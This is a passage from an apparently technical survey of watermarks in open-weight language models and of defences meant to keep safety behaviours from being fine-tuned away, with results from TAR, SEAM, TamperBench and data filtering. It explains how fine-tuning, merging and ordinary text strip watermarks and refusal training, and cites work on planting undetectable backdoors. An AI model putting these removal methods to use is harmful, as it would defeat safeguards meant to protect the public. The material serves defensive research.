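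The students in this experiment learned from the teacher's unedited text, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when developers paraphrase the text first. The trace survived compression of the student and further training by reinforcement learning. Continued training on unmarked text made the trace harder to detect from the student's output, but it was still easy to detect with access to the weights.

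## Can a mark in a model's weights be made unremovable?

An open-weight model can carry a lasting mark only in its weights. This gives the attacker an advantage, because anyone can download the marked model, examine it and retrain it. Well before today's language models, cryptographers asked a similar question about whether a computer program can carry a mark that nobody can remove without breaking the program.

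### Programs that can keep a mark

In program watermarking, an owner makes a marked version of a program that does the same job as the original. A detector later checks whether a suspect program carries the mark. The mark is unremovable if no efficient attacker can turn the marked program into an unmarked one that still works. In *Watermarking Cryptographic Capabilities*, Cohen, Holmgren and colleagues (2018) use a strict version of this definition. The attacker may use any strategy, and wins by producing an unmarked program that gives the right answer on even a small fraction of inputs.

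Cohen and colleagues explain that 2001 work by Barak and colleagues implies an unremovable mark is impossible if the marked program must behave exactly like the original. The argument assumes a tool called indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that nobody can tell which of two equally long programs with identical behaviour it started from. An attacker applies the tool to the marked program. If the unmarked original is padded to the same length and rewritten the same way, nobody can tell the two results apart, so a detector either misses the mark in the first or also flags the second.

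Cohen and colleagues showed that some programs can carry an unremovable mark if the marked program may give wrong answers on a share of inputs so small that no user would notice. The mark can then depend on those rare inputs.

Allowing the marked program to err on rare inputs doesn't help if an attacker can learn the function from its answers. Suppose a program computes y = ax + b, where a and b are secret. An attacker can work out both numbers from two answers and use them to write a new program. The attacker almost certainly missed the rare inputs on which the marked program errs, so two answers from the unmarked original would have led to the same new program. A detector that flagged it would also flag a program whose author had never seen the marked version.

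Pseudorandom functions can't be learned this way. Such a function uses a secret key to turn each input into an output that looks random, and seeing a million outputs doesn't help anyone predict the next. An attacker without the key therefore has to keep using the marked program. Cohen and colleagues built unremovable marks for these functions, again assuming that obfuscation is possible. Anyone can check for the marks with a public key, and they stay secure even if attackers can have other programs marked. Cohen and colleagues also studied programs that decrypt messages or sign documents.

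A language model is more like the linear function. Developers train it on examples of text, and through distillation another model can learn much of the same ability from the first model's answers. A text watermark can survive this copying, but a mark that appears only on a few rare inputs usually would not.

### Random noise in the output biases

In *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (2024), Christ, Gunn and colleagues prove that an attacker cannot remove their mark without making a large change to the model. The proof assumes that the attacker has limited knowledge of good text.

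The last layer of a language model gives every token in the vocabulary a score. In some models this score includes a bias, a fixed number for each token that is added in every context. The scheme draws a random number for each token from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation ε, and adds it to the token's bias. The list of these random numbers, Δ, is the secret key. Tokens become more common in the model's text if their random number is positive and rarer if it is negative.

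An owner who can inspect a suspect model's weights subtracts the original biases x from the suspect's biases c and calculates the inner product

(c − x) · Δ = (c₁ − x₁)Δ₁ + (c₂ − x₂)Δ₂ + … + (cₙ − xₙ)Δₙ,

where n is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. In an untouched marked model, each term is the square of one of the random numbers, so the total is about ε²n. If the change in the biases has nothing to do with Δ, the terms tend to cancel out.

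The owner can also test text without seeing the weights, by adding up the random numbers belonging to the text's distinct tokens. The sum averages zero for natural text and grows with the number of distinct tokens in marked text.

The proof works because an attacker who doesn't know Δ is unlikely to change the weights in the right direction. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, ε is 1, and the detector flags any inner product above 25,000. The mark's length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is about 224, and the inner product is about 50,000. An attacker who knew Δ could reach the cutoff by subtracting half of it, a change of length 112.

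An attacker who doesn't know Δ has to guess a direction, and in 50,000 dimensions almost every direction is nearly at right angles to the mark. A change of length L shifts the inner product by a random amount with a standard deviation of L. Even if the shift goes the right way and is one standard deviation, the attacker needs a change of length 25,000 to reach the cutoff, more than 200 times the length needed by an attacker who knows Δ.

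The theorem also covers luckier guesses, so its bound is a little lower. Embedding the mark takes a change of length about ε√n. Christ and colleagues prove that removing it takes a change of length at least on the order of εn/√(log n). Ignoring constant factors, the removal change must be at least √(n/log n) times as long as the embedding change, or about 57 times for 50,000 tokens with a base-2 logarithm.

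### What the attacker must not know

The theorem treats the original model as the standard of good text. It assumes that the attacker's best guess about the original is the marked model, and that the attacker is equally unsure about every token's bias. Christ and colleagues point out that some limit on the attacker's knowledge is unavoidable, because an attacker who knew enough about good text could train a new model.

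The proof also measures lost quality by the distance between two lists of biases, but a large distance doesn't guarantee worse text. In the example above, adding 112 to every bias moves the list a distance of 25,000 without affecting the model's text, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. This edit would still defeat the weight detector as published, which rejects any model whose biases are too far from the marked ones. An owner could prevent this by subtracting the average from each list of biases before comparing them.

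The guarantee for text also requires that the text contain enough distinct tokens, that the model had a real choice of words at enough of them, and that the attacker change only the biases. Christ and colleagues argue informally that attackers who change other weights could do no better, but they leave the proof to future work.

The researchers tested the scheme on two of Meta's older OPT models by adding more random noise to the biases. Another language model graded the quality of the responses out of 100, and gave unmarked text an average of about 60. With OPT-6.7B and a mark of strength 0.6 or more, noise as large as the mark left the detection rate above 80%. At strength 1, noise twice as large as the mark reduced the quality score to zero, and the detector still caught at least half of the responses.

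These results fit the theorem, but the tests added random noise, which is what an attacker with no information about the original would do. They don't show whether real attackers know that little. The bound is also weak for short passages. At a strength of 0.3, it gives no useful guarantee for texts with fewer than about 125 distinct tokens, and most responses in the experiments had fewer than 100.

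### What happens when people change the model

Gloaguen and colleagues tested this mark and three others against changes people routinely make to downloaded models. They marked Llama-2-7B, changed it, and had each version write 100 passages of 200 tokens.

Two of the others came from distilling text watermarks, one a green-list scheme and the other KTH, which ties word choices to a secret sequence of random numbers. The third, GaussMark, adds random noise to some of the model's weights.

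The table shows the percentage of passages detected at a false positive rate of 5%. Where the researchers tried several methods of quantisation (storing weights less precisely) or pruning (setting some weights to zero), the table shows the lowest percentage.

| Change to the model | Green list, distilled | KTH, distilled | Noise in output biases | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 81 | 98 | 99 |
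| Quantisation to 4 bits | 98 | 77 | 98 | 95 |
| Pruning half of the weights | 98 | 76 | Not tested | 91 |
| Merging halfway with the unmarked original | 50 | 15 | 93 | 68 |
| Merging 90% of the way to the original | 4 | 9 | 35 | 10 |
| Fine-tuning all weights on web text, 500 steps | 35 | 9 | 24 | 48 |
| Fine-tuning all weights on web text, 2,500 steps | 22 | 10 | 23 | 29 |
| Fine-tuning all weights on maths, 2,500 steps | 55 | 12 | 51 | 66 |

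Quantisation and pruning had little effect on the mark. Both are designed to keep the smaller model's behaviour close to the original's, which also preserves it.

Merging weakens a mark by blending in the weights of an unmarked model. By calculation, the merging method used here leaves 71% of the noise in the output biases when the weights are moved halfway to the unmarked original, and 16% when they are moved 90% of the way. This test is harsher than most real merges, because people usually combine models derived from the same release, which would all carry the mark.

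Fine-tuning on web text also weakened the marks a lot, and unlike this kind of merging, it doesn't require an unmarked copy of the model. After 500 steps, detection of the mark in the biases had fallen from 98% to 24%. The text hadn't become less fluent. Its perplexity, which is lower when another language model predicts the text better, fell from 7.5 to 7.1. After 2,500 steps, each mark was detectable in at most 29% of passages, and the detection rate for the KTH mark was close to the 5% that a detector would flag in unmarked text.

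Training on maths damaged the marks less, partly because the researchers tested them on continuations of ordinary web articles. The marks had faded much more when tested on maths problems. Fine-tuning seems to erase a mark mainly in text that resembles the fine-tuning data, so a company that adapts a model to its own field may remove the mark there and leave it in place elsewhere.

Training on more marked text makes the mark last longer, but this requires far more training than usual. Gloaguen and colleagues distilled a green-list mark into GPT-2, a small model from 2019, using about 9 billion tokens instead of the usual 40 million. They tried this with a finished model and with one that had never seen unmarked text. The table gives detection rates at a false positive rate of 1%, measured on 1,000 passages.

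| How the model learned the mark | Before fine-tuning | After 2,500 steps on web text | After 2,500 steps on maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished model, 40 million tokens | 99 | 47 | 48 |
| Finished model, 9 billion tokens | 100 | 63 | 81 |
| New model, 9 billion tokens | 100 | 57 | 91 |

With more than 200 times as much marked text, the mark held up well against training on maths but still faded after training on web text. It isn't clear whether larger models would behave the same way, and testing them would be expensive.

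### How ordinary text gives the mark away

The theorem's conclusion fails here because its assumption about the attacker's knowledge is false. Attackers don't know the original model, but they have plenty of good text, and that text contains information about which way to move each bias.

If a token makes up 1% of ordinary web text and the mark adds 0.6 to its bias, the marked model will use the token about 1.8% of the time. Fine-tuning compares the model's predictions with real text, lowering the scores of tokens the model predicts too often and raising the scores of those it predicts too rarely. For each token, this correction tends to point directly away from the mark, so the attacker moves back along Δ without learning what Δ is. In the earlier example, this is the route of length 112, whereas a blind attacker would need 25,000.

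An attacker needs little text to find that route. A token with a true frequency of 1% will appear about 10,000 times in a million tokens, give or take 100. The attacker can therefore estimate its frequency with a relative error of about 1%, much less than the roughly 80% by which the mark has raised it. Rare tokens are harder to correct, but they contribute little to detection because they seldom appear in the model's text. This calculation assumes that the original model's word frequencies matched those of web text, which is only roughly true.

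A simpler way to remove the mark in the biases is to delete them. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that no prominent open-weight model has biases in its last layer, so a developer would have to add them, and an attacker would know that the original biases were all zero.

Another of their tests shows that a mark can remain in the weights but fade from the text. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving most weights unchanged, including these biases. After 2,500 steps of LoRA on web text, the text detector caught only 62% of passages. The original noise was still in the biases, so a detector with access to the weights could have found it, but training had adjusted the rest of the model to offset some of its effects. An owner might therefore be able to prove where a published model came from but be unable to recognise its text.

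Image generators can have the same problem. Some watermarking methods, such as Meta's Stable Signature, put the mark in the decoder, the network that expands a compressed representation into a full picture. An attacker with the weights could compress unmarked photographs and train the decoder to reproduce them exactly. Any trace of the mark would count as an error, so the training would push the decoder to stop adding it. If an unmarked decoder for the same generator is available, the attacker can swap it in instead.

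### A mark that depends on context

The mark in the biases favours the same tokens in every context, which makes it easy to learn. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) describes a mark that favours different tokens in different contexts and still needs no software beyond the model.

OpenStamp changes the unembedding matrix, the part of the last layer that turns the model's internal state into a score for each token. The change is the product of three matrices:

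1. The first converts the internal state into a form in which passages with similar meanings have similar values.
2. The second uses this form to choose among a fixed set of green lists. The choice is approximate, so the model often uses a blend of several lists.
3. The third adds a bonus to the scores of the tokens on the chosen lists. A secret key determines what each list contains.

Because similar passages lead to similar lists, a paraphrase should keep more of the signal than it would under an ordinary green-list scheme. To test a text of T tokens, the owner compares the probabilities that the marked and original models give each token, using the average

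(1/T) × Σ log(p_marked / p_original).

A high average means the marked model is the more likely source. The score has no fixed distribution for unmarked text, because typical scores differ between human writing and the output of different models. The owner therefore has to choose a cutoff by testing examples, and can't calculate an exact false positive rate the way they could with the green-list formula.

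At similar levels of fluency, OpenStamp identified at least 99.9% of passages from Llama-2-7B, compared with about 87% for the method that adds noise to the output biases and 45% to 55% for GaussMark and the distilled green list. After another model paraphrased the text, OpenStamp's detector still caught 91% of passages from Llama-2-7B and 79% from Mistral-7B, at a false positive rate of 1%. The bias-noise method caught about 72% for both models.

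Bakshi and colleagues also tried to remove the mark with up to 2,500 steps of LoRA training on web text, or about 60 million tokens. All the marks they tested faded, but OpenStamp's stayed the easiest to detect. However, LoRA is a fairly mild attack. In Gloaguen and colleagues' tests, the mark in the biases was still detectable in 94% of passages after 500 steps of LoRA, but in only 24% after 500 steps of full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights. OpenStamp's advantage under LoRA therefore doesn't show how well its mark would survive full fine-tuning.

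The mark also faded when the researchers trained the models to follow instructions, a common step after release. They used the Alpaca dataset of instructions and answers, then tested the models on continuations of news-style articles and on answers to new instructions. The table gives detection rates for Llama-2-7B at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Mark | News-style text | Answers to instructions |
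|---|---|---|
| OpenStamp | 100 | 70 |
| Noise in output biases | 97 | 71 |
| Distilled green list | 95 | 9 |
| GaussMark | 78 | 30 |

For Mistral-7B, OpenStamp's detection rate was only 45% on answers to instructions, which are what people would see if they used the model as a chatbot. Ordinary adaptation therefore already removes much of the mark where it may matter most.

Bakshi and colleagues also tried wiping the unembedding matrix and training a new one. After 800 million tokens, the model's perplexity was still 352, compared with 15 for the marked model, so this attack is impractical. But wiping the matrix removes far more than the mark, and an attacker would do better to fine-tune the marked matrix on ordinary text.

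OpenStamp requires the developer to keep the original unembedding matrix secret, because anyone who has both the original and the marked version can subtract one from the other and recover the whole change. The developer therefore has to mark a model before its first release. The method can't protect the marked copies of four popular open-weight models that Bakshi and colleagues released as demonstrations, because the unmarked weights were already public.

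### Marks made of wrong answers

Like the cryptographic marks, another kind of mark leaves nearly all of a model's behaviour unchanged. The owner trains a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) to make mistakes on a secret set of trigger inputs. To test a suspect model, the owner submits the triggers and checks for those mistakes.

Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, ask when such a mark can survive. In their definition, the marked classifier is wrong on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs. Someone with limited computing power who has taken the model must be unable to tell the owner's test questions from ordinary inputs, and must get more than a fraction 2ε of those questions wrong. Someone who trained a model independently must be able to get at most 2ε wrong, so that the test doesn't accuse innocent developers.

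They prove that every classification task that a computer can learn must allow at least one of the following:

- **A watermark**, as just defined.
- **A defence**, meaning a model whose owner either answers an attacker's questions with few mistakes (at most 7ε) or notices that the questions are unusual, without rejecting ordinary ones.
- **A transferable attack**, meaning questions that look ordinary but fool every model that anyone with similar computing power could train.

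The proof is based on a contest between someone who adds a mark and someone who tries to remove it. Both may choose their methods at random, and a standard theorem of game theory guarantees a stable outcome. If the remover does well enough, the removal method can serve as a defence. The defender runs it on incoming questions and rejects them if the method detects an attack or its answers often differ from the model's. If the marker does well enough, they have questions that removers can't answer correctly. Those questions form a watermark if an independent developer can answer them, and a transferable attack if no one with similar computing power can.

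The guarantee for the watermark is very weak in practice. If learning the task takes computing power S, the theorem covers only removers that use less than roughly √S/log S. For a trillion units of computing, that is about 25,000 units, or one part in 40 million. Fine-tuning usually takes much less computing than the original training, but still far more than this limit. Because of the same gap, Głuch and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that defenders may need the square of the attacker's computing budget.

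A task may allow more than one of these options, and the theorem doesn't show which ones a given task allows. Simple tasks, in which a modest number of examples is enough to identify the right rule, always allow a defence, even against attackers with unlimited computing power, and some of these tasks also allow a watermark.

Głuch and colleagues built an artificial task to show that transferable attacks exist. Half of the task's inputs are encrypted. The attacker encrypts an input close to the boundary between two categories, where mistakes are most likely. The defender can't tell that this input is unusually hard, because all encrypted inputs look alike.

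The theorem covers only classification and marks that use triggers, so none of this applies directly to marks in a language model's text. But the theorem does distinguish being hard to find from being hard to remove, two properties that are easy to confuse.

A trigger mark is a backdoor that the model's owner planted. Goldwasser, Kim and two co-authors showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, in some cases, a dishonest developer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find. But Goldwasser and three co-authors later proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that a user can sometimes remove backdoors without detecting them.

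Their proofs require assumptions about the true answers that the model is meant to learn. For example, if the true rule is linear, then f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r, so a user who suspects that x is a trigger can find f(x) without asking the model about x. The user picks r at random, asks the model about x + r and r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, both answers will be right at least 98% of the time. Repeating this with new values of r and taking the most common result makes a mistake very unlikely.

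The same procedure would remove an owner's trigger mark as easily as a criminal's backdoor. It works because the user knows something about the right answers independently of the model. Natural language follows no rule this simple, so someone who wants to clean a language model needs another source of right answers, such as ordinary text.

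## Do safety behaviours in open-weight models survive tampering?

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety behaviours just as it can erase a watermark in its weights, and some people try to remove those behaviours deliberately. A model whose only safeguard is refusal training will usually stop refusing after a few training steps on harmful examples. Researchers have therefore proposed dozens of defences to preserve a model's refusals or its lack of harmful knowledge. Developers must build these defences before release, without knowing what the attack will be, while attackers can inspect the finished weights before choosing the data, method and length of training.

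Most of these defences change how the model responds to further training. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, a number that is high when the model predicts its training text badly. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each step moves the weights the opposite way. The learning rate sets the size of the steps.

### Rehearsing the attack

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, describe a method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which simulates attacks before the model is released. The developer starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, and then repeats a cycle up to 750 times:

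1. Run a simulated fine-tuning attack of 64 steps on the model.
2. Measure how unsafe the attacked version is.
3. Adjust the original so that the same attack would leave it safer, without losing general ability.

In symbols, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ₁ × E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ × L_retain(θ).

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over the simulated attacks. L_TR is high when the attacked model is unsafe. L_retain is high when the model predicts harmless text badly, or when its internal activity on that text has drifted from what it was before TAR. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between safety and ability. Computing how each original weight affects the outcome of a whole attack may not be feasible, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed change added to the weights.

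The results depended heavily on how L_TR was defined. Models trained to maximise the attacker's loss learned to make it spike in the first few steps of the attack, but it soon fell again. Tamirisa and colleagues got better results by training the attacked model to be as uncertain as possible about the next token of dangerous text, which eventually held back the simulated attack throughout.

The researchers tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct using WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge without revealing any. The undefended model answered 70.5% of the biosecurity questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. After 26 fine-tuning attacks, each 500 steps long by default, the TAR model scored 35.2% on average, while models treated with four other unlearning methods scored 61% to 66%. TAR was less consistently effective against attacks unlike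 those used in its training.

TAR also reduced the model's general knowledge somewhat. In the biosecurity experiment, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test, fell from 67.3% to 54.7%. TAR helped much less when Tamirisa and colleagues used it to protect refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, prompts designed to get past refusals succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

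### Making harmful training destroy the model

SEAM, introduced by Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, lets the attacker's training proceed but is designed to make it ruin the model. The developer minimises

L_ul(θ) + α × L_up(θ) + β × cos(g_a(θ), g_b(θ)),

where g_a is the gradient on harmful examples and g_b is the gradient on harmless ones. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite, so minimising it pushes them apart. L_ul rewards the model for predicting harmful answers badly, which means an attacker needs more steps to teach them. L_up trains the model to refuse the same harmful requests. The constants α and β set the balance.

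The effect of the cosine follows from a short calculation. If an attacker takes a small step with learning rate η to reduce the harmful loss, the loss on harmless text changes by about

−η × |g_a| × |g_b| × cos(g_a, g_b),

which is an increase whenever the cosine is negative. Suppose both gradients have length 1, the learning rate is 0.01 and the cosine is −0.5. Each step then adds about 0.005 to the loss on harmless text. If that continued for 200 steps, the loss would rise by 1 and the model's perplexity would be about 2.7 times as high. But the developer sets the cosine only at the released weights, and it can change as the attacker moves away from them.

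Before any attack, SEAM lowered Llama-2-7B's average score on four general tests only slightly, from 51.6% to 50.8%. Wang and colleagues then attacked the defended model with 1,000 harmful examples for 250 steps at various learning rates. Mild attacks left the model mostly harmless, and the strongest brought its general score below 30%, close to guessing on some tests.

They counted an attack as successful only if harmfulness rose above 10% while the general score stayed above 30%, and they report that no attack in their main set met both conditions. An attack in another test narrowly did. For that test, they built the defence using seven categories of harmful content and attacked it with the remaining ones. The mildest attack raised harmfulness to 11.7%, compared with 27.1% for the undefended model, and left the defended model's general score at 49.7%.

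Wang and colleagues also found that a collapsed model is extremely hard to restore, but an attacker whose copy collapses can start again from the original download. The researchers tried several attacks adapted to the defence, but left for future work attacks designed to teach a particular harmful task while preserving general ability.

### Disrupting internal activity

Other defences change the patterns of activity inside the model. RepNoise trains the model until its activity on harmful answers looks like random noise. Circuit breaking trains the model until that activity is at right angles to what it was before. Both are meant to leave an attacker with little useful structure to build on.

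Wang and colleagues suggest a reason why RepNoise's noise protects less well as attacks use more examples or higher learning rates. They compared the gradients from 100 batches of harmful text with those from 100 batches of harmless text. In the RepNoise model, the harmful gradients were scattered at random but not clearly separated from the harmless ones. Over many batches, the random parts could cancel out and leave a direction in which the model can still learn. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from a two-dimensional picture of gradients from selected parts of the model.

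Resistance to fine-tuning doesn't guarantee resistance to other attacks. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that models defended with TAR or SEAM are also vulnerable to attacks that need no training.

### A common test for 21 models

Defences are hard to compare when their developers use different attacks and measures. Hossain and colleagues point out that developers often report resistance to thousands or even tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred. Their benchmark, TamperBench, tests every model with the same attacks.

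The study covered 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that each had an added defence. Of the nine kinds of tampering, two used harmless training data, six used harmful data and one altered the model's internal activity. For each model and attack, an automatic search tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that didn't reduce the model's abilities beyond a set limit. Harmfulness was scored from 0 to 1, based on how fully the model complied and how specific and convincing its answers were.

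Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. In a smaller test, Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct 0.93, so larger models were no safer. Training on harmless data also made models more harmful, though less so than training on harmful data.

TamperBench allows a relative drop of at most 10% in a model's MMLU-Pro score. When the search maximised harmfulness without this limit, it selected a version of Qwen3-8B whose score had fallen from 59% to 18%. The limit matters because the harmfulness score may not reflect such damage, since an answer can be specific and convincing without being correct.

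MMLU-Pro is a reasonable stand-in for the abilities an attacker might care about, though it can't measure all of them. When MMLU-Pro scores fell by 10% or more, scores on tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions fell by as much in 79% to 89% of cases. The researchers used a sample of 560 MMLU-Pro questions, so a few models that had lost slightly more than 10% may have passed the 10% cutoff by chance.

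Among the five defended models, TAR did best, with a worst-case harmfulness 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. But the TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Around 8 points of that loss came from failing to give answers in the requested format, and the rest from wrong answers. Since the 10% limit applies to each model's own starting score, an attacked TAR model needed only about 16% to pass. Its lower harmfulness may therefore be partly due to its lower capability.

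CRL, a defence that extends circuit breaking, gave some protection against accidental loss of safety behaviours. After fine-tuning on harmless data, average harmfulness was 0.26 with CRL and 0.35 without it. Under malicious attacks, the average was 0.85 with or without CRL.

Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences themselves and applied each to three models. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to 7–9%, yet average harmfulness after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70. Four others changed average harmfulness by no more than 0.04 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

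Several of these defences were designed for weaker attacks, so the researchers also tried an attack with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data, and tuned two of the defences against it. Booster, which trains the model so that a simulated harmful step achieves little, cut harmfulness on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength version of the same attack, every setting of both defences ended at 0.82 or higher. Booster might therefore be useful to a company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers and can limit what they do, but nobody can impose such limits on a downloaded model.

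### Training for longer

An attacker may need only ordinary training, continued for long enough. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) surveyed fifteen defences and found that each was built around a limited attack. Some protect the model against changes up to a certain size. RepNoise removes information from the model's internal activity as it is when the defence is applied, TAR trains the model against a short simulated attack, and SEAM relies on a relationship between gradients that the developer sets before release. Nothing maintains these protections once someone else controls the training.

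The researchers tested six of the fifteen defences on four models, at three learning rates each. They trained every model on 9,000 harmful examples three times over, for a total of 3,375 steps. In all 72 runs with a defence, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. Harmfulness rose by an average of 0.372 on the 0-to-1 scale that TamperBench uses, though the test questions were different.

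The smallest increase in harmfulness since release was only 0.022, so comparing defended models with undefended ones is more informative. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one ended at 0.528. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over the same range of training as in the undefended model, so the defences often did little to delay it.

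Some runs also damaged the model. The table shows four of these runs, all at the highest learning rate. General ability is the average score on four tests.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness at the end | Ability at release | Ability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2-7B | 0.393 | 45.1% | 53.7% |
| CTRAP on Zephyr-7B | 0.521 | 57.4% | 50.1% |
| VAA on Qwen3-8B | 0.241 | 45.5% | 25.5% |
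| VAA on Zephyr-7B | At most 0.069 | 42.5% | 37.8% |

Vaccine and VAA train a model to stay safe when its activations or weights change slightly. Vaccine failed in the run shown, and the attacked model became more capable. CTRAP is meant to make a model collapse under harmful training, but the attacked model kept most of its capability and became far more harmful. Qwen3-8B trained with VAA came closer to collapse.

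VAA on Zephyr-7B was the one clear exception, with low harmfulness at every learning rate and every checkpoint. But the undefended Zephyr scored 66.4% on the general tests, and VAA had lowered that score by more than a third before any attack. Zloczower and colleagues also note that they only tested attacks up to a certain length, so they can't say whether VAA would hold under a longer one.

The study ran each setting only once and repeated the same examples instead of adding new ones. It also didn't test TAR, SEAM or RepNoise directly, although SDD, one of the six it did test, ties learning harmful behaviour to a decline in general ability, much as SEAM does. For TAR and RepNoise, Zloczower and colleagues point to earlier work by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, who overturned the original conclusions by repeating the attacks with small changes, such as a different random seed.

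### Relearning at different speeds

An attack's learning rate can matter as much as its length. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) propose a defence called SpecDef and prove a limit on it. They also compared how quickly defended models relearn biology, running attacks of up to 510 steps and recording how long each model took to score above 60% on the biology part of WMDP.

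The table shows six of the models, with step counts averaged over three runs. RMU is an unlearning method that, like RepNoise, pushes activity on dangerous text towards noise. Deep Ignorance is the model trained on filtered data.

| Defence | Score before the attack | Steps at the lowest learning rate | Steps at 10 times that rate | Steps at 30 times that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-3.1-8B) | 48.2% | 93 | 20 | 10 |
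| RepNoise | 32.5% | Not reached | 30 | 33 |
| RMU | 25.9% | Not reached | 30 | 23 |
| Circuit breaking | 25.1% | 300 | 23 | 23 |
| TAR | 29.0% | Not reached | 66 | 66 |
| Deep Ignorance | 40.8% | Not reported | Not reached | 126 |

Someone who tested TAR only at the lowest learning rate would have greatly overestimated it. At that rate, the model had gained less than two percentage points after 510 steps, but at ten times the rate it passed 60% after 66 steps. None of the ten earlier defences in the comparison stayed below 60% at every learning rate tried.

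The undefended model also needed between 10 and 93 steps, so only the additional steps are due to a defence. At the two higher rates in the table, TAR took roughly three to seven times as many steps as the undefended model, a real delay but still only a few dozen steps.

The undefended model started at 48.2%, which is surprisingly low given that Tamirisa and colleagues measured 70.5% for a close relative. The undefended model probably had much of the knowledge already and gained points by learning how to answer this kind of question. Part of the apparent relearning in the other models may also be the result of learning how to answer the questions.

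### Leaving the knowledge out

All the defences in the table except Deep Ignorance suppress knowledge that the model has already learned. For Deep Ignorance, O'Brien and colleagues filtered that knowledge out of the training data. To build their keyword list, they had a language model extract technical terms from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons. The filter flagged any training document that contained at least two of these terms. More than 91% of the training documents were not flagged, so the slower classifier had relatively few to process.

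The researchers trained the classifier on about 198,000 examples to separate worrying biology from ordinary biology and other text. The strict version of the filter didn't use the classifier and dropped every flagged document. A weaker version did the same for the first 500 billion tokens of training, but for the last 50 billion it used the classifier to keep flagged documents that it classed as harmless. In that final phase, the weaker version dropped about 5% of the documents, compared with 9% for the strict version. The filtering took a day and a half on 80 GPUs.

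The models had 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers replaced the documents they removed, so the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same amount of text. They found no loss of ability on tests unrelated to the filtered material.

Measuring what the filtered models knew was harder, because a model can do well on WMDP's biology questions without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used two stricter tests. One removed the questions whose answers three other models could guess without seeing the question, which left 868. The other used 1,076 questions and scored each answer separately, so that the model couldn't compare the options.

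They then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this better than models with circuit breaking, and the researchers reported a more than tenfold improvement over earlier defences. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopaedia articles didn't bring the knowledge back either, whereas circuit breaking quickly stopped working under the same treatment. A company that adapts a filtered model to its own documents is therefore unlikely to restore the missing biology by accident.

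O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a lot in absolute terms. Their attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They think finding good training text may be the greater obstacle.

### When the prompt supplies the answer

The researchers tested how well filtered models can use dangerous information that someone gives them. They had another language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then asked each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract, so the filter had removed facts but not the ability to read and reason about them. A filtered model that can search the web might therefore still use dangerous information it finds. However, an attacker who can find the right paper can also read it, so the model may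 add little in such cases.

Circuit breaking helped here, because it disrupts the model's handling of dangerous text whatever its source. Models with both defences resisted answering even when the abstract was in the prompt. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

Filtering may also work only against misuse that requires specialised knowledge. Other researchers have removed toxic or otherwise harmful text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, whereas being rude or complying with a harmful request takes no special knowledge. If they are right, filtering can't replace refusal training, because a model trained without text about pathogens may still write a threatening letter unless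 it is also trained to refuse.

### Why the two tests of filtering differ

O'Brien and colleagues report resistance over 10,000 steps, but Rosati and colleagues found that the strictly filtered model passed 60% after about 126. The learning rate may explain part of the gap. O'Brien and colleagues used a single rate. When Rosati and colleagues tested half that rate, the filtered model stayed below 60% for all 510 steps, but at one and a half times the rate it didn't. The result at the lower rate is weak evidence of resistance, because Rosati and colleagues note that this is about the lowest rate at which the unfiltered model learns effectively.

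Rosati and colleagues also used different questions, reporting scores on WMDP's biology questions rather than on the stricter tests. The filtered model started at 40.8%, below what it could have scored by always choosing the longest answer, so it had plenty of room to improve without learning any biology.

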